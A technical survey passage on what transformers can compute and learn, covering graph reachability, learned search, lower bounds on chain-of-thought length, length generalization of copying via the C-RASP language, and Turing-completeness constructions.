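Ye and colleagues showed that whether a network learns the algorithm can depend on its training graphs. They trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on random graphs of 20 points. It was almost perfect on new random graphs, but it failed on nearly every graph made of two separate chains of 10 points, or of two separate groups of 10 with every point linked to all the others in its group. The longest distance in these graphs is 9, which two layers can handle.

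If relabelling the points of a graph never changes how a layer works, the weights of the simplified transformer split into two parts. One part combines information only from points whose sets overlap, and so carries out the algorithm. The other adds up information over the whole graph and marks two points as connected if both have many links. This is often right in a random graph, but in a graph made of two separate groups of 10 points, this part wrongly marks every pair that spans the groups as connected.

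The loss function determines which part grows. If z is the network's score for a pair of points, the loss in the theory is

αz for an unconnected pair

−log(1 − e^(−αz)) for a connected pair

where α is a positive constant. With α = 1 and a score of 0.01, raising the score of a connected pair reduces the loss about a hundred times as fast as raising the score of an unconnected pair increases it. If the connected pair is further apart than 3^L, the algorithm gives it a score of zero, so the only way to raise the score is to strengthen the link-counting part. A training set with many such pairs therefore teaches the network to count links. If all the distances are within reach, the algorithm already handles the connected pairs, and the unconnected ones push the link-counting part towards zero.

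As predicted, a two-layer transformer trained only on random graphs with distances up to 9 handled the two chains. Including a small share of graphs with longer distances did little harm, but training only on distances that were too short did. A one-layer network, whose limit is 3, did best when the training distances went up to 3. When they stopped at 2, it failed on longer chains, and when they went up to 4, it struggled to learn the algorithm. This may be why adding layers did not help in the first experiment, since most random graphs of 20 points contain no distances near the limit of a deeper network. The theorems cover only the simplified transformer with non-negative weights, but the training method based on them also worked on an ordinary one.

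### Learned search and its limits

Deduction usually requires finding the next step of a path, not just answering yes or no. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to name the next point on a path from a given start to a given goal, in a graph with one-way links and no cycles. The difficulty depends on the "lookahead", the number of steps the model must search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. In ordinary random graphs the lookahead is usually 1 or 2, and a model trained on these did badly on anything deeper. Saparov and colleagues therefore built graphs in which all lookaheads were equally common and shortcuts did not work. A six-layer model trained on 883 million of these examples was nearly perfect on graphs of up to 41 points, including kinds it had not trained on.

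To find the model's method, they altered individual attention weights and input tokens and recorded which changes affected the answer. The vector at each point stores a set of points that can be reached from there. In each layer, attention adds the set stored at a point on the edge of the first set, so the distance covered can double with every layer. An untrained model showed no sign of this method. The trained model often merged smaller sets than it could have, since it had more layers than its training graphs required. That may be why a model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14 but nothing greater.

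However, with eight layers and 236 million examples, the share of training runs that learned the task fell almost to zero as the maximum graph size increased. Larger models were no more likely to succeed on graphs of up to 31 points. Writing out the steps made the task easier, and a fixed number of layers was then enough, but those models also struggled with larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues concluded that standard training will not give future transformers a robust ability to search. Their evidence comes from small models trained from scratch on one task, so it gives limited support for a claim about large models.

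Newer theory is more favourable to written steps. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, analysed depth-first search, in which the model moves to an unvisited point and goes back one step when there is none. They measured a layer's size as the number of heads times the vector length times the bits per number. On a graph of N points with about N² links, a one-layer transformer needs a size proportional to N², because the two ends of a link are separate tokens and a single attention layer cannot pair them before it looks for the link that leaves the current point. With two layers, a size of about N log N is enough.

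The first layer copies each token's predecessor, so the token for the end of a link also contains the link's start. The second layer has two heads. One adds c₁ to the score of every point linked from the current point and subtracts c₁ from the score of every point already visited. The other adds a smaller amount, c₂, to the score of the point from which the search arrived. If the search came from t to u, has already tried v and could still go to w, then w scores c₁, t scores c₂ and v scores 0, so the model moves to w. Once w is exhausted too, t has the highest score, so the search goes back to t.

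Additional layers let the model look ahead before it chooses a branch. With k ≥ 3 layers, it can detect whether the goal is within 1 + 2^(k−3) links, which is 2 links for three layers and 129 for ten. When the goal is further away, the model may still choose a poor branch, so additional layers do not guarantee a shorter search.

Ma and Sojoudi also proved that gradient descent finds the two-layer solution, and that this solution works on every graph of the same size. The training data consist of a single small graph with its points relabelled in every possible way. In an experiment with 16 points, the trained model eventually chose a correct move in all 64,325 test situations from 300 random graphs. However, they fixed the first layer and trained only the attention scores of the second, from carefully chosen starting values. Their result shows that search can be learned under favourable conditions,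 but Saparov and colleagues found it unreliable when they trained whole networks.

### How many steps a model must write

A chain of thought can take a transformer past the limit on a single pass only if the chain grows with the problem. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that any procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times is a constant-depth circuit with majority gates. The best accuracy of such circuits on a task is therefore a ceiling for every model whose chain has been erased or replaced by filler, however the model was trained. If TC0 ≠ NC1, the ceiling for tracking five objects through random even rearrangements is 1 in 60, the same as guessing. Small transformers trained to write the steps solved every length tested and fell to chance when He and colleagues erased the chain. On two sets of competition-style mathematics problems, open models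 lost 52 to 82 percentage points of accuracy without their chains. The ceiling for such problems is unknown, though, and some of the loss may be due to the unfamiliar format.

These results do not determine how fast the chain must grow. If TC0 ≠ NC1, reachability needs more than about log n tokens, because a chain of that length does not let a transformer compute anything outside TC0. Known running times add little. If a problem takes at least t(n) steps on an ordinary computer and a pass takes about n², the chain must have at least t(n)/n² tokens, but nobody has proved that reachability takes more than about n steps. Stronger bounds require further assumptions about attention.

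Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, use a model called the bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO, which limits how much information a transformer can bring together to write one token. Cut the input at any point into a prefix and a suffix. Information from the prefix can reach the end in two ways:

- as a summary of at most a bits, computed without access to the suffix;
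- as at most b tokens of the prefix, the ones with the highest attention scores, where each token's score depends on the token itself, its position and the suffix.

The output may be any function of the summary, these tokens and the suffix, and it must be correct wherever the input is split into prefix and suffix. Parity needs only a one-bit summary, the parity of the prefix. To model a chain of thought, Tomlinson and colleagues apply the same limits to each token the model writes and treat the chain so far as part of the suffix.

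They proved that with a and b fixed, reachability in a graph with m links requires a chain of length at least proportional to m. The proof constructs a graph in which attention selects only useless links. The graph has p = 2a + 4 separate paths of equal length. All the links are in the prefix, and the question, "does start i lead to end j?", is in the suffix.

1. Choose one possible summary and one possible question. Because the score of a link does not depend on the other links, one can work out in advance which b links would score highest, and place them in the graph.
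2. The summary, these links and the question determine the next token. Add it to the chain and repeat this for all c tokens.
3. Do the same for each of the 2^a summaries and p² questions. This fixes at most 2^a · p² · c · b links.
4. If this is less than m/2, there is some stage along the paths at which at least a + 2 of the p links are still free. Their ends can be rearranged in (a + 2)! ways, which is more than the 2^a possible summaries.
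5. Two different arrangements therefore have the same summary. Some question has the answer "yes" for one and "no" for the other, but the model receives identical information at every step, so it writes the same chain and gives the same answer to both.

The chain must therefore have at least m / (b · 2^(a+1) · p²) tokens. With a = b = 1 this is m/144, and with a = b = 10 it is about m divided by 12 million. The chain must therefore grow at least in proportion to the number of links, but the bound is not a useful estimate for any real model. The best chain that Tomlinson and colleagues constructed under realistic conditions takes about n² tokens for n points, which grows at the same rate as the bound only if nearly every pair of points is linked. Some problems that are too hard for one BAPO step need a chain shorter than the input. For example, if each point has exactly one outgoing link and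 the links are listed in order, following k links takes k tokens.

In tests on graphs of 5 to 101 points, GPT-5.2 was nearly perfect at every reasoning setting, and the number of tokens it used grew roughly in proportion to the size of the graph. Without reasoning, its accuracy fell quickly to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same drop and used more tokens when it reasoned. This growth fits the bound, but it would also occur if the models were simply wordy. Limiting the length of the chain gives better evidence. When GPT-5.2 had to write its steps in exactly 50 or 100 words, it was only somewhat more accurate than when it answered directly, but 200 words were enough for nearly perfect accuracy on 101 points. These results also count against Saparov and colleagues' pessimistic conclusion, at least for graphs of this size and models that are allowed to write out their search.

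*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* proves a similar bound from a different assumption, that each head copies from a single position. Once some input symbols are fixed by Hahn's method, every vector depends on at most c of the remaining symbols. Fixing up to c more symbols for each head, layer and generated token therefore fixes the whole chain. If the chain is much shorter than the input, most of the input is still free but can no longer change the answer. Parity depends on every free bit, so its chain must grow at least in proportion to the input length N. The same is true of finding the middle digit of a product or the median of a list. For multiplication, a chain of about N log N tokens is enough, far fewer than the roughly N² that the school method needs.

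The bound for reachability comes from translating parity into a graph. The graph has two parallel tracks, "even" and "odd", with one stage for each bit. A 0 links each track to itself at the next stage, and a 1 links each track to the other. The path from the "even" start ends on the "even" track exactly when the number of ones is even. The required chain length is proportional to |E| log |V|, where |E| is the number of links and |V| the number of points. This is about the length of the input when the points have binary names, and a chain that searches outwards from the start achieves it. Small transformers trained on such chains had perfect accuracy on graphs of up to 35 points, while those trained without them did no better than chance on all but the smallest graphs.

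The two models of attention lead to the same conclusion about reachability but differ on simpler problems. In BAPO, parity takes a single step and majority needs a chain. But softmax attention can compute majority in one layer, and trained transformers usually fail at parity, so BAPO is better understood as a hypothesis about how much information attention can carry in practice than as a description of the architecture. The hard-attention bound matches how trained networks behave on parity, but it does not apply to softmax attention, which can represent parity without a chain. Both bounds also concern the worst case. For softmax attention with a fixed number of layers, reachability is still known only to need more than log n tokens, and whether a transformer could learn to solve it with a chain much shorter than the input is an open problem.

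## Copying text longer than any seen in training

Copying a string requires no search or arithmetic, and a small transformer easily learns to do it at the lengths in its training data. It can usually copy longer strings too if no symbol occurs twice, but it usually fails if symbols repeat. Circuit classes do not explain this difference, because both versions of the task are in AC0 and transformers can represent both.

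### Matching symbols and counting back

A network given the input #cadb# can continue with cadb by finding the earlier occurrence of the current symbol and writing whatever followed it. The current symbol is #, and c followed the earlier #, so the network writes c. It then writes a because a followed c, and finds d and b the same way. Two layers are enough. In the first, each position stores the symbol before it. In the second, the current position attends to positions whose stored symbol matches the current symbol. Researchers call the head in the second layer an induction head. The method does not depend on the length of the string.

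Matching only the last symbol fails on #abac# after the model copies the first a, because one earlier a is followed by b and the other by c. Matching the last two symbols solves this, because b followed #a and c followed ba. But matching the last k symbols still fails if some stretch of k symbols occurs twice with different continuations. In a random string of n zeros and ones, the longest repeated stretch typically has about 2 log₂ n symbols, which is 11 for a string of 50 and 14 for a string of 150. A value of k that is large enough for the training strings can therefore be too small for longer ones.

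The network could instead copy by position, attending exactly n positions back to write each symbol, where n is the length of the string. This works for every string, but training on short strings does not adjust attention across the greater distances that longer strings require.

### A language whose programs count

C-RASP, which Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024, is a programming language for describing what transformers compute. A program computes a series of values at every position i, each either a truth value or a whole number. It can test which symbol is at i, combine truth values with AND and NOT, and add, subtract, compare or choose between numbers. The only operation that moves information between positions counts the positions j, up to and including i, where some condition holds, and the program must already have evaluated that condition at j.

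A program that checks whether brackets balance takes five lines:

1. opened(i) = number of j ≤ i with "("
2. closed(i) = number of j ≤ i with ")"
3. bad(i) = closed(i) > opened(i)
4. errors(i) = number of j ≤ i where bad(j) is true
5. balanced(i) = (errors(i) = 0) AND (opened(i) = closed(i))

The answer is the value of the last line at the last position. For the string)( the values are:

| Position | Symbol | Opened | Closed | Bad | Errors |
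|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 0 | no | 0 |
| 2 | ) | 1 | 1 | no | 0 |
| 3 | ) | 1 | 2 | yes | 1 |
| 4 | ( | 2 | 2 | no | 1 |

The totals match at the end, but the error at position 3 makes the answer "not balanced". A transformer can count and compare in the same way it solves majority. This program needs two layers because line 4 counts something that depends on earlier counts. According to *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025), C-RASP can express everything that finite-precision transformers compute, and infinite-precision transformers can compute everything in C-RASP.

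Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, added two ways to use position. A local relation restricts a count to a fixed distance, such as j = i − 1. A periodic relation tests, for example, whether i is even. With a local relation, a program can count how often b has come directly after a, and so it can copy a string of distinct symbols by matching. (Such a string cannot be longer than the alphabet, so to get inputs of unlimited length, Huang and colleagues have the model copy the same string over and over.)

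No program can copy arbitrary strings. While it writes the copy, its only information about the original comes from the program's counts and a fixed number of recent symbols. Suppose it uses ten counts and the original consists of 100 zeros and ones. Each count is at most about 100, so there are roughly 10^20 combinations of counts but about 10^30 strings, and many different strings produce the same counts. The program continues in the same way after each of these, so it copies at most one correctly. Addition and multiplication are impossible for the same reason, because adding 0 to a number or multiplying it by 1 amounts to copying it. A program cannot compute parity either, because periodic relations apply to positions and not to counts. It also cannot determine whether a or b occurred last if any number of other symbols may come afterwards.

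### The theorem and its idealised learner

Huang and colleagues proved that a certain idealised learner generalises to longer inputs on every task that C-RASP can express. For each n, the learner considers transformers that accept up to n tokens. It keeps those that are right on every input of up to n/2 tokens, and picks one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest possible. The complexity is a sum that includes:

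- the numbers of layers and heads;
- the number of bits per weight;
- the size of the weights and the ranks of the matrices that produce the values;
- the squares of the attention scores that the positional encodings alone produce between the first position and each of the others.

The last item discourages attention between distant positions unless the data require it. The length of the vectors costs nothing.

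If a C-RASP program with local and periodic relations solves the task, then for all large enough n, every transformer that the learner picks after training on inputs of up to n/2 tokens is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens. The proof relies on a single program working at every length, so the transformer's complexity never has to exceed some fixed value. Only finitely many algorithms stay below that value. Each wrong algorithm fails on some input, and the learner discards it once the training data include that input, so eventually only correct algorithms remain. The same holds for transformers without positional encodings if the program uses no positional relations.

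Huang and colleagues proved only a weaker converse. For a task such as copying arbitrary strings, the complexity of any transformer that works must grow with the length of the string. If the test strings can be much longer than the training strings, the learner keeps failing at some lengths, however long the training strings become. It may still generalise to exactly twice the training length. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which models trained on 30-digit additions could handle 60 digits, although models trained on 15 digits failed at 20.

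The theorem's learner is given every possible short input, fits them all perfectly and minimises complexity directly, whereas ordinary training follows gradients on a sample of inputs. Ordinary training also has no penalty on attention between distant tokens, though Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights keep such attention weak in wide networks. The theorem assumes that positional encodings affect the calculation only through the distances between tokens, and it covers only learned absolute encodings and networks with no positional encodings. An extension called C*-RASP, which *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* applies to chains of thought, lets the vocabulary grow as well as the input length.

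The predictions nevertheless matched what trained networks did. Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. The table lists whether a C-RASP program exists for each of eight tasks:

| Task | No positional relations | Local and periodic relations |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, two symbols | yes | yes |
| Majority, 26 symbols | yes | yes |
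| Three interleaved majority problems | none found | yes |
| Sorting | yes | yes |
| Copying distinct symbols | no | yes |
| Copying with repeats | no | no |
| Parity | no | no |
| Addition | no | no |

Networks without positional encodings generalised where the middle column has a "yes", and networks with absolute encodings generalised where the last column does. Membership in AC0 does not predict which tasks generalise, since copying and addition are in AC0 and majority is not. The predictions also held for 17 simple pattern-matching tasks, 13 of which have programs. But for each task, Huang and colleagues chose the network size and learning rate that did best on lengths of 51 to 100. The successes therefore show that training can find a generalising solution, but not that a typical run does. The failures are stronger evidence, because this selection favoured generalisation.

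### How long the training strings must be

The theorem does not give the length at which generalisation begins, and Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can compute such a length from the size of the program, even for programs with only two layers. With such an algorithm, one could find out whether a program accepts at least one string by checking every string up to that length. A C-RASP program can check whether a string encodes a whole-number solution to a polynomial equation, with the number of x's in the string as the value of x, and so on. The algorithm would therefore make it possible to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a whole-number solution, but Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can do this for every equation. The result of Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues concerns the worst case, so ordinary tasks may need only short strings.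 For transformers with a fixed number of bits, a bound can be computed, but it grows exponentially with the size of the program, and some programs need strings that long.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, worked out how the number of training strings trades off against their length, for fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings. Their bound on the error at greater lengths is proportional to

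1 / (N × a(K))

where N is the number of random training strings, K is their maximum length and a(K) is the probability of at least C successes in K tries, each with probability 1/s. Here s is the size of the alphabet, and C is a limit on how many successive changes of state it can take to expose a difference between the learned network and the correct one. With two symbols and C = 15, a(15) is 1/32,768 and a(30) is about 0.57. Doubling the length of the strings therefore reduces the number required by a factor of nearly 19,000. Doubling it again helps little, because a(K) cannot exceed 1. Their experiments, with test strings five times as long as the training strings, supported the prediction that a few long strings can be worth more than many short ones.

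### Deciding the question for regular languages

A regular language is a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure that decides whether a regular language has a C-RASP program without positional relations. It illustrates the problem with two languages that look almost the same. Strings in the first are made of the blocks ab and bbaa, and strings in the second are made of ab and aabb.

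The height is the running total when each a counts as +1 and each b as −1. In the language of strings built from ab and bbaa, the height rises to 1 during ab and goes to −1, −2 and −1 during bbaa. At −1, the program must distinguish a falling height from a rising one. An extra counter tracks this by adding 1 for each b that reaches −2 and subtracting 1 for each a that reaches 0, so it is 0 on the way down and 1 on the way up. A string belongs to the language exactly when the height ends at 0 and always stays between −2 and 1, and the extra counter is always 0 or 1.

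In the language made of sequences of ab and aabb blocks, the height is 1 after a block's first a and again after aab, but another a may follow only after the first a. A counter could record the visit to height 2, but it would have to reset at the end of the block. Both blocks end with a b that takes the height from 1 to 0. If that b lowers the counter in aabb, it also lowers it in every ab, so a long series of ab blocks makes the counter drift without limit. No program exists for this language unless it can use a local relation, in which case the previous symbol determines whether another a may follow at height 1.

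The general procedure searches for counters that stay within fixed limits however long the string is. It makes these counters available to the program and searches again, until they identify every state of the automaton or no new counter helps. If it stops before every state is identified, the language has no program. The procedure's running time is polynomial in the number of different effects that strings can have on the automaton's state.

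Yang, Veseli and colleagues tested the theory on 125 regular languages. They trained transformers without positional encodings on strings of up to 50 symbols, and the networks had to give the state of the language's automaton after each symbol. On languages with a program, accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond the training length, in tests of up to 500 symbols. On the others it fell sharply, typically soon after 50. Testing at 500 symbols is much harder than at the 150 used in the earlier experiments, but the researchers also selected their networks more generously. For each language, they chose the settings that did best on the longest strings, tried up to 1,000 random starting points to get five networks that fitted the training lengths, and plotted the best of the five.

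### What pretraining changes

These networks learned a single task from scratch, whereas a large language model has already been trained on enormous amounts of text that involve copying. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tests whether this training removes the limits. Besides copying, it uses a retrieval task in which the model gets a string and a query symbol and must name the symbol to the right or left of the query symbol in the string. A C-RASP program exists for retrieval if the query symbol occurs once, or if the task uses its first occurrence, but not if the task uses its last. Whether the model must look left or right doesn't affect whether a program exists, and neither does copying forwards or backwards.

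Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters did not follow this pattern on strings of 10 to 50 symbols. They were always better at retrieving the symbol on the right, and better at copying forwards than backwards. They copied strings with repeated symbols almost perfectly, which small networks cannot do beyond their training lengths, but did badly on questions about the first occurrence. Pretraining had made the models good at what ordinary text requires, and 50 symbols is probably well within the lengths they were trained on.

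Repeats also caused errors in longer texts. When the models copied paragraphs of about 500 tokens of randomised Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless pseudo-Latin filler text, their errors almost always began at a token with more than one continuation elsewhere in the paragraph, where matching alone cannot determine the next token. The same models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly, presumably because the meaning helped them choose the next token.

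Veitsman and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters on each task, using strings of up to 100 tokens, and tested it on strings of up to 200. The difference between left and right largely disappeared, so the preference for one direction came from the pretraining text. Accuracy was perfect on every task that has a program, and fell on copying with repeats and on questions about the last occurrence. Forward copying depended on induction heads and backward copying on similar heads that retrieve the preceding symbol. Fine-tuning strengthened whichever heads the task needed. The evidence that the other limits survive pretraining comes from one fairly small model with absolute positional encodings, so it may not apply to the largest models.

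Most current models use rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so attention scores depend on distance. Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, proved that fixed-precision transformers gain the equivalent of periodic relations if the angles repeat. In conventional RoPE the angles never repeat, and the encoding instead lets a head look back a fixed number of steps, up to a limit set by the precision. ALiBi, an encoding that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, also provides only local information at fixed precision, according to *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025). None of these abilities helps a network retrieve a symbol from n positions back when n varies.

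Much larger models with long contexts still fail on repetitive strings. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings of two symbols and to turn lists of measurements into Python lists. All three failed on a substantial share of inputs, and on longer ones the success rate often fell well below 50%. A single wrong symbol counts as a failure, so a model that gets 99.9% of symbols right would copy only about 37% of 1,000-symbol strings correctly. In another test, the researchers repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols up to a length of 1,000 and flipped some symbols at random. The more blocks were left unchanged, the less often each model copied the string correctly, as expected if the models rely on matching.

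One remedy is an encoding that gives each token a row and a column, with a new row at each line break. If the original and the copy are on successive lines, each symbol of the copy is directly below the one it repeats, however long the string is, so copying needs only a local relation in two dimensions. One-layer transformers with this encoding copied perfectly at up to 1,000 times their training length, and 12-layer transformers at up to 100 times. The theorem does not cover such networks, since it assumes that positions form a single line. The encoding needs line breaks in the right places, but a variant that learns to assign rows and columns also generalised to longer strings without line breaks.

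## Simulating a computer step by step

A model that writes out its reasoning has to keep looking up what it wrote earlier, so the limits on copying also affect chains of thought. These limits matter for the theory's broadest claim, that a transformer writing out its steps can compute anything a computer can.

### A machine that adds one

Theorists state this claim in terms of the Turing machine, an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in the 1930s. It has an endless tape of cells that each hold one symbol, a head that stands at one cell, and a finite set of states. At each step, a fixed table of rules determines, from the current state and the symbol under the head, which symbol to write there, which way the head moves, and which state comes next. Turing machines can carry out every known step-by-step procedure. A class of systems is Turing complete if, for every Turing machine,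 some member of the class computes the same thing.

The machine below adds 1 to the binary number 1011, which occupies cells 1 to 4. It scans right to the first blank cell, then moves back left, turning each 1 into a 0, until it reaches a 0 or a blank, which it turns into a 1.

| Step | Cell | State | Reads | Writes | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | start | blank | blank | right |
| 1 | 1 | scan | 1 | 1 | right |
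| 2 | 2 | scan | 0 | 0 | right |
| 3 | 3 | scan | 1 | 1 | right |
| 4 | 4 | scan | 1 | 1 | right |
| 5 | 5 | scan | blank | blank | left |
| 6 | 4 | carry | 1 | 0 | left |
| 7 | 3 | carry | 1 | 0 | left |
| 8 | 2 | carry | 0 | 1 | stops |

The tape now contains 1100.

### One simulated step

Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021), in *Attention is Turing Complete*, showed how to convert any Turing machine into a transformer that simulates it, writing one token per step. Each token contains the machine's state, the symbol under its head and the head's previous move. One encoder layer processes the input, and three decoder layers produce the tokens. Suppose the transformer has written the tokens for steps 0 to 6 and must now write the one for step 7.

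1. The feed-forward part of the first decoder layer looks up the rule for each token so far. For step 6, "carry" and 1 mean write 0, move left and stay in "carry". The network now has the next state.
2. The second layer finds the head. It counts a move to the right as +1 and a move to the left as −1, and averages the moves of steps 0 to 6 with equal weights. Five moves right and two left give 3/7. The positional encoding supplies 1/7, and together the two numbers identify cell 3.
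3. The third layer finds the last step at which the head stood at cell 3. For each earlier step j, at cell c_j, it computes (3 − c_j) / (7(j + 1)) + 1 / (147(j + 1)²) and attends to the step for which the result is closest to zero. Step 3 gives about 0.0004, and every other step is at least 0.02 from zero. Step 3 wrote a 1, so the head will read a 1.
4. The network writes the token "carry, 1, left".

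If the head has visited the cell several times, the small second term in the formula makes attention pick the latest visit. If the head has never been there, attention falls on the step just before, and the network treats the cell as blank. While the machine is still scanning the input, the network copies the symbols from the encoder.

The construction uses hard attention. Its numbers need more bits as the computation gets longer, but about log T bits are enough for T steps.

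### What each length of chain adds

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, adapted the simulation to a transformer without an encoder, the design of today's language models. Their network also stores cell number x as a fraction x/i, alongside 1/i, where i depends on the position. Cell 3 might therefore be 3/4 at one position and 3/7 at another. To compare cell numbers, the network forms the list (x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i) for each and applies layer normalisation, which removes the common factor 1/i. Both versions of cell 3 become (3, 1, −3, −1)/√20, and the dot product of two such lists is 1 only if the cell numbers are equal.

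They proved that about t written tokens are enough for t steps of a Turing machine. In the other direction, a Turing machine can do anything a transformer does with t tokens on an input of length n, using memory proportional to t + log n, or time of about t² + n² if one ignores logarithmic factors. The power of a chain therefore depends on how its length grows with the input:

| Tokens written | Becomes possible | Upper limit |
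|---|---|---|
| About log n | No known problem | Logarithmic memory |
| About n | Simulating any finite automaton, including the five-object problem | Memory of about n and time of about n² |
| About n² | Deciding whether a path leads from one point to another | Memory of about n² and time of about n⁴ |
| Any polynomial in n | Every problem in P | P |

The limit for logarithmic chains has been lowered to TC0. Finding a path takes n² tokens with this general method, but far fewer with a direct search of the graph. A transformer with a linear chain cannot recognise every context-free language unless some parsing algorithm takes only about n² steps. The best known algorithm takes about n^2.37.

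The simulation assumes attention that averages over all positions tied for the highest score, precision that grows with log n, and a slightly generalised form of layer normalisation. The upper limits hold without the special attention or normalisation. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that if the chain can be any length, even transformers with unique hard attention, which stay inside AC0 in a single pass, can recognise every language that a Turing machine can.

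### Rounded numbers

In practice, language models use softmax and numbers of 16 bits or fewer. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, can represent every whole number exactly only up to 256, so a network that stores counts in it soon makes mistakes. Softmax causes another problem because the gap between the right step and the next best shrinks roughly with the square of the number of steps. The gap was about 0.02 in the worked step above, but after a million steps it is around 10^−12, and softmax would need enormous weights to turn that into a clear preference.

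Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, avoid both problems by storing everything as −1, 0 or 1. Their network writes one token per machine step and regularly writes out the head's position in binary. To find the current position, it adds the moves made since the last recorded position, one layer at a time. To find the latest step that wrote to the current cell, it does a binary search that takes one layer per bit. The gaps between attention scores shrink only slightly as the computation gets longer, so moderate weights are enough. An extra feed-forward step after each attention layer rounds any value within a quarter of −1, 0 or 1 to that number. By their estimate, bfloat16 is enough for about 10^38 tokens. However, the number of layers and the length of the vectors grow with the logarithm of the length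 of the longest computation the network must handle.

### Chains with summaries

Some systems have the model periodically summarise its reasoning and continue from the summary alone. For a simulated Turing machine, the summary consists of the tape, the state and the position of the head. Brösamle and Eckstein proved that the size of the network then depends on how much tape the machine uses rather than on how long it runs. A machine that takes a million steps on 100 cells needs a few million tokens in total, but never more than a modest multiple of 100 in its context at once. The model has to summarise each time it has written a number of tokens proportional to the summary's length. If it summarised more often, the summaries would make up most of the total, and if it waited longer, the text would outgrow the tape.

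They tested this by training small transformers to imitate a program that solves Sudokus by trial and error. A six-layer network learned the method well with summaries after every 512 tokens. A network of the same size, trained without summaries on chains of up to 16,384 tokens, began to fail well before that length. Adding two layers fixed this, while going from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. This fits the low-precision theory, which requires larger networks where the older theory required more digits.

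A larger network with summaries, trained only on puzzles that take up to 4,096 tokens, solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, which take between one and nine million tokens each. Those 92 solutions contain at least 92 million tokens, and eight attempts failed, so a fatal error occurred less than about once in 11 million tokens. But every Sudoku has 81 cells, so a harder puzzle only adds more segments like those in the training data. A problem that needs more working memory as it gets longer would be a harder test.

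### One network for every length

Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, argue that most proofs of Turing completeness concern a family of networks rather than a single model, because the precision or the context window (the longest text the network can process) grows with the problem. A deployed model has a fixed window and fixed precision, and its power depends on what the surrounding software does when the window is full. If the software replaces old text with a summary, the system has constant working memory and can do no more than a finite automaton. If the window slides along a stored text, and the software deletes a token from the front whenever it adds one at the end, the system has memory proportional to the input. If the software lets the model run Python programs, the system is Turing complete whatever the network does.

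The point about definitions is sound, but the constant memory is enormous. A window of 256,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can hold 10^1,280,000 different sequences, so a deployed model will never fail because it has run out of them.

Some fixed networks have limits even with a window of unlimited length. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, studied networks of the same general type as Pérez and colleagues', with softmax, ordinary floating-point numbers and no positional encodings. These networks can check whether an input contains exactly five a's, but not whether it has more a's than b's, because a rounded sum stops changing after enough equal terms. If such a network never stops writing, its output eventually repeats a cycle, and no token occurs twice within the cycle.

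Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved that no network with fixed precision and rotary positional encodings can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought. At fixed precision the encoding eventually repeats, and small attention weights round to zero. They also proved a limit for unlimited precision. Changing one earlier symbol in a text of n tokens changes the output of an L-layer softmax network by at most

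C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where C depends only on the network. If the right token must always win by some fixed margin, the network therefore fails on long enough inputs. But C can be very large. A position whose attention score is 20 higher than all the others has 485 million times the weight of each, which is still 99.8% of the total among a million positions.

Their remedy is an agent, a loop that calls a network repeatedly and keeps the tape in an external memory. In each round the network applies only one rule, so fixed precision is enough for any Turing machine. They tested a similar loop on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. The model chose the next operation, simple software fetched the two numbers, and the model calculated the result. On expressions with 30 operators, the loop was more accurate than answering in one go, by 23 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 18 for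 Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM-4.5-Air. The theorems can't explain this gain, because even these expressions are far shorter than the lengths at which precision runs out. A more likely reason is that the model never had to find its place in a long text. On short expressions the loop could do worse than answering in one go, because every extra call was another chance to make a mistake.

### Chains that generalise stay inside TC0

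Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, asked which chains of thought a transformer can learn on short problems and still produce correctly on longer ones. They used C-RASP, the counting language that largely predicts which tasks generalise in length, and let a program repeatedly write a token, add it to the input and run again. With a finite vocabulary and the usual positional relations, every yes-or-no problem that such a program can solve is in TC0, however long its chain of thought.

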